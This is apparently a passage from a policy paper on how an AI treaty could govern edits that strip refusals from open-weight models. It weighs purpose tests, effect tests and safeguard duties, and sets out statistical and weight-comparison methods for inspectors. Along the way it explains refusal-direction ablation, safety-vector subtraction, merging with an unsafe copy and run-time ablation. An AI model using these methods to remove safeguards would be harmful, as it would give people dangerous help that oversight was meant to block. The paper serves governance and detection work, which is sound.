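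$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Attempts on the same model aren't independent, since a model that resists one person's method may resist other people's too. If developers found a defence that reliably stopped edits made without training, the argument would no longer apply to models with that defence. No defence has yet done this in independent tests on a wide range of models.

Base models are a bigger problem, because they have no trained refusals to remove. If an authority protected the refusals of the pathogen model's chat version but let the developer publish the base version too, it would protect very little. The base version would be less convenient to use, but someone could fine-tune it on helpful answers without teaching it to refuse. The authority therefore has to deal with base models when it decides what developers may release, because no change to the exemption would solve this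 problem.

### Can other controls replace refusals?

For many hosted models, safeguards outside the model can replace the refusals that an edit removes. Suppose a company edits its own model to stop refusing medical questions, and runs it behind classifiers that check every request and reply. If the classifiers block everything harmful that the model used to refuse, the edit hasn't made anyone less safe. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could often define the required protections by a system's inputs and outputs, for example by requiring filters on certain requests. A company could then change the weights freely as long as the whole system still met the standard.

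This doesn't work for a downloaded copy, because users can switch the filters off, and international inspectors would be unlikely to notice. Baker and colleagues describe inspections for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they accept that a frontier model might also be dangerous when used on a small scale. They think that security features in the chips, or devices that monitor the connections between chips, might eventually make it possible to check small deployments. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, but the model would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

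Governments could also act against companies that distribute edited models. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open-weight models could reach platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but concedes that US law can't easily reach companies and data centres abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to open-weight models without other measures moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends several layers of control, including legal responsibility for companies that distribute these models commercially. Both positions seem reasonable. Taking edited models off large platforms would make them harder to find, though it wouldn't stop a determined user. But if a treaty expressly permits the edit, a platform can argue that users who upload edited models have done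 nothing wrong.

No treaty can retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and forbidding their misuse may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, even though the licences prohibited it.

Bengio and colleagues describe assessing a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The same test can apply to edits. Another edited copy adds very little risk if the model already has a public version without refusals, as nine of the ten models in Young's study do. Excluding safety-relevant edits would therefore matter mainly for models released after the treaty took effect, and only until unrestricted copies of them became common.

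### Ablation without a weight change

Narrowing the exemption would not affect run-time ablation, which doesn't change any weights. That seems like a good reason to think the whole argument is about the wrong rule.

As the objection shows, changing the exemption can't protect refusals by itself, but it doesn't follow that a treaty should ignore edited files, which are easier to share and use.

It also suggests that a treaty would do better to require anyone who offers a powerful model to other people to keep approved safeguards working, whether or not the weights have changed. This would cover services that remove refusals with a permanent edit, a small fine-tuning run or run-time ablation, as well as services that switch off their classifiers. The company that replaced its model's medical refusals with equally good classifiers would comply.

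With this duty in place, the exemption could stay as it is, as long as it applied only to the rules on training and the treaty said that it doesn't affect any duty to maintain safeguards. The argument's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong. A treaty that depends on safeguards must not let the exemption excuse their removal, but drafters can prevent that without excluding safety-relevant edits from the exemption.

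The duty would have to cover people who publish edited weights as well as those who run a service. Otherwise a publisher could say it never deployed anything. Private use on someone's own computer would remain largely out of reach, whether the person edited the weights or changed the activations.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, published a proposal to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a system could make the original developer consider foreseeable edits before releasing a model, much as SB 1047 would have done, and hobbyists would have no duties. This would be easier to enforce, because there are few large developers. But a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and the publishers and hosts of edited copies can then do more than the developer to limit the spread of those copies. The proposal doesn't rule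 out other approaches, so a treaty could also place duties on publishers and hosts.

### The cost to research and useful edits

A ban on all safety-relevant edits would prevent the tampering tests that authorities need. It would also make defences much harder to develop, since researchers have to attack a defended model to find out whether the defence works. Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body make exceptions to the training limits for activities such as safety evaluations, and a treaty could do the same for edits.

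A narrower rule would let researchers edit models freely but restrict publication of the edited models. That would still make some safety research harder. Casper and colleagues say that the open release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Publishing edited models can help in a similar way, by letting other researchers check a result without repeating the edit. Approved researchers could still share edited models privately, but people outside established institutions would probably find it harder to get them.

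Security companies also want models that refuse less. According to Gizmodo, the company that runs the Abliteration.ai service advertises its latest model for offensive cyber work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. These customers don't necessarily need weights that anyone can download, since a hosted service could screen its users and their requests. Defenders may also lose fairly little if the exemption excludes these edits. Ablation barely improved the models' scores on the defensive tasks in David and Gervais' tests, though those models were small and refused few of the tasks to begin with.

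If the treaty prohibited any weakening, it could also ban corrections of false refusals. Wang and colleagues' more careful edit made Llama 2 7B Chat much more willing to answer harmless requests and raised its compliance with harmful ones by less than one percentage point. Banning such an edit would make little sense. Their simpler version greatly increased compliance with harmful requests, which is clearly a material weakening. Drafters will have to decide how to treat edits that fall between these two.

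A rule based on effects could also penalise people for accidents. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. Compression might have similar side effects. Companies would have to check refusals after every change to a model, which would bring back some of the work the exemption was meant to save. That extra work seems justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for a small model with no dangerous abilities. The exclusion should therefore apply only to models that could do serious harm without their refusals.

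### Which treaties need the exclusion?

The argument holds for treaties under which an authority approves open releases partly because the models refuse harmful requests. Other treaties need either a different rule or no rule.

| Kind of treaty | Does it rely on refusals? | What to do about the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Limits training and capability, like Scher and colleagues' draft | No, unless models become dangerous enough to need controls on inference | Leave it alone; narrowing it wouldn't protect refusals while small training runs remain free |
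| Allows deployment only if a model has no dangerous capabilities | Only if evaluators test models that still refuse | Leave it alone, and have evaluators remove refusals before testing |
| Requires approved safeguards on hosted models | Partly, because classifiers can replace refusals | State that it doesn't affect the host's duty to maintain safeguards |
| Approves open releases partly because the models refuse | Yes | Exclude safety-relevant edits or create a separate duty, and cover small training runs and publication too |

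A single treaty could combine several of these approaches, but it doesn't have to. Scher and colleagues expect governments would probably divide their draft among several agreements. Governments could therefore leave the exemption broad in an agreement that limits training, and put the rules about removing safeguards in another on releasing open-weight models.

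## Where could a treaty draw the line, and could inspectors check it?

A treaty that relies on refusals needs wording that prohibits weakening them but still allows ordinary engineering. Drafters could list banned methods, list permitted ones, base the rule on the editor's purpose, base it on the measured effect on the model, or require anyone who deploys a model to keep approved safeguards working. Laws on chemical weapons, hacking tools and image generators provide precedents, as does one company's licence for its AI models.

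Five cases help to compare these rules. Each starts with a powerful open-weight model that an authority approved partly because it refused 95% of harmful requests.

- A company rounds the weights to fit the model on a phone, and the refusal rate slips to 93%.
- A developer corrects false refusals with Wang and colleagues' more careful edit, which hardly affects genuine refusals.
- A safety laboratory ablates the refusal direction to find out what the model can do, and keeps the edited copy to itself.
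- Someone subtracts a safety vector from the model, so that it refuses almost nothing, and publishes the result.
- A company offers the model online with its original weights, but ablates the refusal direction while the model runs.

Most drafters would probably want to allow the phone version, the correction and the laboratory copy, but ban the published model and the online service.

### Listing methods

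A ban on refusal-direction ablation would allow the phone version. It would ban the laboratory copy unless it had an exception for research, and it would miss the subtracted safety vector. The drafters could also ban task-vector subtraction, but people also use it to make models less toxic. The false-refusal correction uses the same projection as ablation but along a different direction, so a broadly worded ban would cover it by mistake.

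The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of countries coordinate their export controls, had a similar problem with hacking tools. In 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), a US export rule, the controls covered the systems that deliver and command intrusion software and the technology for developing it. They didn't cover the intrusion software itself, as the law firm Akin Gump notes of the US version.

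When the Bureau proposed adding the controls to US rules in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the controls covered more than the drafters intended and would require licences for a lot of legitimate business. Many also warned that the restrictions on technology could cripple security research. The United States went back to the other members and negotiated changes, published in December 2017. The new text excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and software limited to basic updates. The US rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original controls.

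A list of banned editing methods would probably meet the same objection, because researchers who build defences against abliteration need to share details of how it works. Drafters can avoid some of the delay by including a research exception from the start. However, they shouldn't copy the US exemption for published software. That exemption makes sense for openly shared security research, but edited models also spread through publication.

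The US rule created a general permission for most exports of these tools, but the permission doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's consent. So even a rule that starts from a list of technologies may end up depending on what people intend to do with them.

The opposite approach is to list the transformations that people may make freely and require approval for all others. New ways to remove refusals would then need approval from the day someone invented them. But so would the false-refusal correction, the laboratory copy and any useful technique that the drafters hadn't thought of. The rule wouldn't cover the online service, because run-time ablation doesn't transform the weights.

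A permitted list also has to describe exact procedures, because general names cover too much. If it simply allowed "pruning", it would allow Wei and colleagues' removal of safety-critical weights. "Merging" has the same problem. If $\delta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$ is the safety vector, the average of the two models is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \theta_{\text{unaligned}}\right) = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta.$$

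Averaging a model's weights with those of its unsafe copy is the same as subtracting half the safety vector, which is the difference between the two sets of weights. A list exempting only a few simple procedures, such as rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value, could still spare companies a lot of paperwork. It works better alongside another rule than on its own.

### Asking about purpose

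The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by what people intend to do with the chemical, so it doesn't need a complete list of banned chemicals. In the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, however it is produced. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is "intended for purposes not prohibited" and its type and quantity are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

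The convention also has lists, called schedules, but they only identify chemicals for verification. An unlisted chemical can still be a weapon, so the ban covers a new nerve agent as soon as someone makes it for a prohibited purpose. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general rule that covers every method with a list of known editing methods for inspectors to look for. The treaty's technical body could then update the list without changing what the treaty prohibits.

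A purpose test gives sensible results in all five cases. The phone version and the false-refusal correction have legitimate purposes, and the laboratory copy resembles the protective work that the convention exempts. Publishing the model and running the online service would break the rule if the purpose was to help people get harmful answers.

The purpose of an edited model is hard to prove. With chemicals, inspectors can compare the stated purpose with the amount, since medical research doesn't require tonnes of nerve agent. This check doesn't work for weights, because a single copy is enough to supply everyone. Inspectors could instead look at who receives the copy. An edited model that stays on a laboratory's computers fits a research purpose better than one on a public website, although researchers sometimes publish models so that others can check their work.

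The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies a purpose test to software. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover both edited weights and a service that alters only the activations. Because the offence includes adapting, it applies whether or not the editor trained the model. Covering adapted models matters because, according to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images.

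The same Act contains parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Another UK provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, also uses the phrase "makes or adapts a thing". The official text still marks the abuse-image offences as prospective, meaning not yet in force, so no court has ruled on how far the wording reaches.

Under the Act, a website that hosts users' files commits no offence if it didn't know that a file was a generator and promptly removes it after finding out. The same rule would be sensible for sites that host open-weight models, because they can't test every upload.

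The offence has defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for researchers. Today's Family Lawyer reports that UK provisions let trusted organisations check whether AI models have protections against producing illegal images. A treaty would also have to state who may make a laboratory copy.

The purpose test suits abuse-image generators because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make one. But people remove refusals for many reasons, including security testing and objections to a company deciding what its users may ask. Someone who publishes an edited model can honestly claim no harmful purpose, even though others will use it to cause harm. A purpose test would also miss a company that weakened a model's refusals through careless fine-tuning.

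### Measuring the effect, or keeping safeguards in place

Under an effect test, the authority compares how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after a change. The published model breaks the rule because it refuses almost nothing, whatever its editor's method or reason. The phone version and the correction are lawful if the rule tolerates small drops in the refusal rate. The laboratory copy needs an exception because it would fail the test by design. The rule must also apply to the whole system, not just its weights, or it will miss the online service.

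The duty to keep approved safeguards applies only when someone deploys a model, so it doesn't affect the laboratory copy. It also lets a company replace a refusal with something equally effective.

The chip company NVIDIA has used a term like this in a licence for its open-weight models. The conditions of use that NVIDIA (2024) published that June didn't mention guardrails, the licence's word for safeguards. NVIDIA later added a term under which users automatically lost their rights if they bypassed or weakened a guardrail in the model. In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) limited this to users who do so "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A newer agreement from NVIDIA (2026), released in April, has no guardrail term.

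The exception for a replacement guardrail is an improvement because it lets a company replace a refusal it has removed with classifiers. But the October 2025 term still covers any reduction in effectiveness, however small. Read literally, it could end the licence of the company that made the phone version. It also has no express exception for research, so the laboratory would have to argue that keeping its copy private counts as a similar guardrail. The word "circumvent" in the term probably covers run-time ablation.

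A licence is much weaker than a treaty. A user who breaks it loses permission to use the model, but NVIDIA has to find that user and enforce the penalty. The company can also drop the term from later agreements, as it did in 2026.

The table compares the five rules. It assumes that the banned list names only refusal-direction ablation and that the effect test has a limit of five percentage points.

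| Rule | Phone version | False-refusal correction | Laboratory copy | Published model with a subtracted safety vector | Online service with run-time ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned methods | Allowed | Allowed if the list describes ablation narrowly | Banned without a research exception | Allowed until the list names the method | Banned, unless the list covers only weight changes |
| Permitted transformations | Allowed | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval | Not covered |
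| Purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the authority can prove a harmful purpose | Banned if the authority can prove a harmful purpose |
| Measured effect | Allowed | Allowed | Banned without a research exception | Banned | Banned if the rule covers whole systems |
| Duty to keep safeguards | Allowed if the system still meets the standard | Allowed if the system still meets the standard | Not covered | Banned if publishing counts as deployment | Banned |

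The duty to keep safeguards handles these cases best, but it needs an effect test to decide whether a system still meets the standard, so a drafter would do well to combine the two.

### A sample clause

A short version of the combined rule might read:

> No one may publish a covered model, or offer its use to others, if the system refuses harmful requests at a rate more than five percentage points below the approved rate on the Authority's test. This ban applies whatever caused the drop. It does not apply where other safeguards block the same requests, or to copies that approved researchers share only with each other.

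A "covered model" would be one that the authority thinks could help someone do serious harm if it didn't refuse. The clause allows the phone version, the correction and the laboratory copy, but bans the published model and the online service. It compares each copy with the approved model rather than the previous copy, so a series of small changes can't add up to a large loss.

It still fails in several ways. An average can hide a serious loss in one field. Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit of Kimi K2 cut refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on their own prompts. If such requests made up a twentieth of the authority's test and nothing else changed, the overall refusal rate would fall by

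$$\frac{93}{20} = 4.65 \text{ points},$$

which the clause permits. The authority could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but would then need many more prompts to measure each one reliably.

The significance of a five-point drop also depends on the starting rate. If the approved model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests, the clause lets an edited copy refuse only 94.5%. The copy would then answer 5.5% of harmful requests instead of 0.5%, or eleven times as many. A limit on the ratio could be too strict, because an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the number of answers but adds only two per thousand requests.

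The clause is based on refusal rates, although the treaty is meant to prevent harmful help. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer dangerous questions with safety information instead of declining them. Its refusal rate would drop sharply, and the clause would ban the model even if every reply was harmless. The authority could count harmful replies instead, but a judge would need enough expertise to tell whether a chemical procedure, for example, would work.

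The exception for other safeguards should apply only to hosted systems. As written, someone could comply with the clause by publishing an edited model with a good filter, even though anyone who downloads the model can switch the filter off. The clause also does nothing about base models.

### Comparing the weights

If the original and edited models are both public, anyone can compare them without the editor's cooperation. The simplest check is to compare hashes of the two files. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they don't, the inspector learns only that something changed, not how much changed or what effect it had.

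Hashes are more useful for confirming a permitted transformation. If a company says it rounded the approved model's weights by a specified procedure, an inspector can repeat the procedure on the original and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the company's file. A match means the company made no other change. This works only if the procedure produces exactly the same numbers on every computer, so the treaty could permit only procedures that do.

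To learn what kind of change someone made, inspectors can subtract the edited matrices from the originals. For a plain ablation, the earlier formula for weight orthogonalization gives

$$W - W' = r(r^\top W).$$

This is the rank-one change described earlier, and its output direction $r$ is the same in every edited matrix. Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the matrix from the earlier example and a second one:

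$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The differences are

$$W_1 - W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.56 & 1.32 \\ 2.08 & 1.76 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 - W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 2.4 \\ 0.96 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In all four columns, the second number is four-thirds of the first, as in $r$. The original matrices have nothing in common that would produce this pattern.

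For real matrices with thousands of rows, an inspector can use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits any matrix into rank-one pieces in order of size:

$$W - W' = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Here each $\sigma$ is the size of a piece, and $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. After a plain ablation, the first piece accounts for nearly all of the difference, and small errors from storing the numbers make up the rest. The vector $u_1$ points along the refusal direction or directly opposite it. By contrast, rounding a whole model to 4 bits normally leaves errors spread over a great many pieces.

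The inspector can then check whether $u_1$ is the same in different matrices by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is 1 or −1 if the vectors lie along the same line. For two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

in size. If dozens of matrices all give values close to 1 or −1, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation.

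This reveals the type of edit but not its effect on safety. The false-refusal correction has the same rank-one pattern, and Han and Takahashi's patch for strengthening refusals is also a rank-one change. An inspector can calculate the original model's refusal direction and compare it with the direction in the edit. In the earlier two-number example of a false-refusal correction, the full correction is at right angles to the refusal direction, so the overlap is 0. With only half the correction ($\lambda = 0.5$), the ablated vector is $(1.4, 0.2)$, and its overlap with $r$ is

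$$\frac{0.6 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.2^2}} = \frac{1.0}{1.414} \approx 0.71.$$

A high overlap is good reason to test the model's behaviour, but no particular value separates a safe edit from a harmful one.

Subtracting a task vector leaves a different pattern in the weights. If the vector is public, the inspector can check whether the difference between the two models' weights is a multiple of it. Otherwise, the difference may look much like the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Edits that optimise the matrices numerically don't have to follow the rank-one pattern either, and run-time ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so the difference is zero. So although finding the rank-one pattern is strong evidence of ablation, its absence doesn't show that a model still has its refusals.

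All these comparisons require a copy of the model as it was just before its refusals were removed. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, often in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm. If a model was fine-tuned, merged and compressed before someone removed its refusals, comparing it with the first release would not separate the removal from the earlier changes. Publishers could help by stating which model they started from and giving its hash.

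To check a closed model, inspectors need its owner to let them see the weights. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, and accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A government that considers its best model's weights a military secret may refuse to show them to anyone.

### Testing only the outputs

Inspectors who can't see a system's weights can still send it requests and check whether it refuses less than the approved version. If it does, they can't tell from its replies whether someone changed the weights, the activations, the system prompt or the filters. The cause hardly matters under a duty to keep safeguards, because the operator is responsible for the whole system, but the test is much less useful for enforcing a ban on particular weight edits.

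Inspectors have to test the system in the form that customers use. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, the edited Llama 2 7B was far more likely to comply with harmful requests without its default system prompt, so if customers can remove the prompt, inspectors need to test the system with and without it. They should also test unannounced, through ordinary customer accounts, because the public may not get the same system that an operator presents at a formal inspection.

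A fall in the measured refusal rate can also happen by chance. Suppose inspectors draw 1,000 prompts at random for the approved model and another 1,000 for the edited one. If the models refuse shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{1000} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{1000}}.$$

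For a fall from 95% to 90%,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10}{1000}} \approx 0.0117,$$

or 1.17 percentage points. The 5-point fall is about 4.3 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the standard error is about 1.06 points, and the 2-point fall is only 1.9 times as large. Statisticians usually look for a difference of about two standard errors, so this result wouldn't quite show that refusal had fallen at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point fall by that standard, inspectors would need about 2,200 prompts per model.

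Showing that the refusal rate has fallen is easier than showing that it has fallen by more than the treaty allows. If the measured fall is 5 points, the true fall could reasonably be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.3 points. To be two standard errors above the sample clause's 5-point limit, the measured fall would have to be about 7.5 points.

The result can therefore depend on who must provide the proof. An edited model that refuses 90% of the prompts stays on the market if the authority must show that the fall exceeds 5 points, but comes off if the publisher must show that it doesn't. The phone version stays on the market under either rule, because its measured fall of 2 points is consistent with a true fall of up to about 4.1, which is still below the limit. Requiring proof from publishers seems reasonable for the most dangerous models, but it would be a heavy burden for small developers.

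Inspectors can get more from the same number of prompts by giving both models identical ones. Much of the chance variation comes from some prompts being easier to refuse than others, and this cancels out in a paired comparison. Suppose the edited model answers 25 prompts that the original refused and refuses 5 that the original answered. Refusal still falls from 95% to 93%, but the standard error is now

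$$\frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{25 + 5 - \frac{(25-5)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0054.$$

The 2-point fall is now about 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real change. The gain depends on the models agreeing on most prompts, as a model and its compressed copy probably would.

Separate limits for different harms require larger tests. With only 100 prompts per category and no pairing, a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% is about 1.3 standard errors, so inspectors could easily miss it. Testing many models also produces false alarms. If inspectors tested 1,000 edited models whose refusals hadn't really changed, and flagged every fall of more than two standard errors, they would wrongly flag about 23. They should repeat the test with new prompts before taking action.

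### Who chooses the prompts and the judge?

A larger sample doesn't help if the prompts are badly chosen. A developer that picks its own prompts may choose requests that its model handles well. If the authority publishes its prompts, developers can train models to refuse those and little else, but keeping them secret means governments and developers have to trust the authority not to favour anyone.

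Governments also disagree about what a model should refuse. The original Qwen model in Ko's study refused some questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. If the test included such questions, the treaty could forbid people from publishing a model that discusses a historical massacre. The test prompts should therefore cover only dangers all member governments recognise, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. Even then, the governments would have to agree on where legitimate chemistry or security work ends.

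One workable arrangement would let each government add prompts to a large secret pool and object to the others' choices. The authority would draw a random sample for each test and retire those prompts afterward. The pool should include several languages, because some models refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data.

The choice of judge can affect the result by more than the sample clause's limit, as the 8.4-point gap between keyword counts and an automatic judge in Young's tests shows. Even consistent errors matter. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of refusals and wrongly counts 5% of other replies as refusals. A true fall from 95% to 90% would then appear as

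$$(0.95 - 0.05) \times 5 = 4.5 \text{ points},$$

which is below the limit. In practice, the errors may also differ between original and edited models, because editing changes the style of the replies.

Inspectors should use the same judge for both models and check a sample of its decisions by hand. They could also use two judges from different developers and have people read the replies on which the judges disagree. If the judges disagreed on 5% of replies, a test with 1,000 prompts for each of the two models would leave 100 replies to read. That is manageable for a powerful model, but not for every model uploaded to a public website.

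### Copies that nobody shares

None of these checks covers an edited model kept on a private computer, because inspectors have no way to get the file for comparison or to question the model.

A treaty could make it illegal to possess an edited model, as the UK did for AI models that generate child sexual abuse images, but enforcing this would be very intrusive. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, border officers can require a person to unlock their devices if they reasonably suspect that person of carrying digital abuse material. Few governments would accept similar searches for a language model that many people use for harmless purposes. The rules would have to focus on people who publish edited models or offer them as a service, because inspectors can obtain the published files or test the services.
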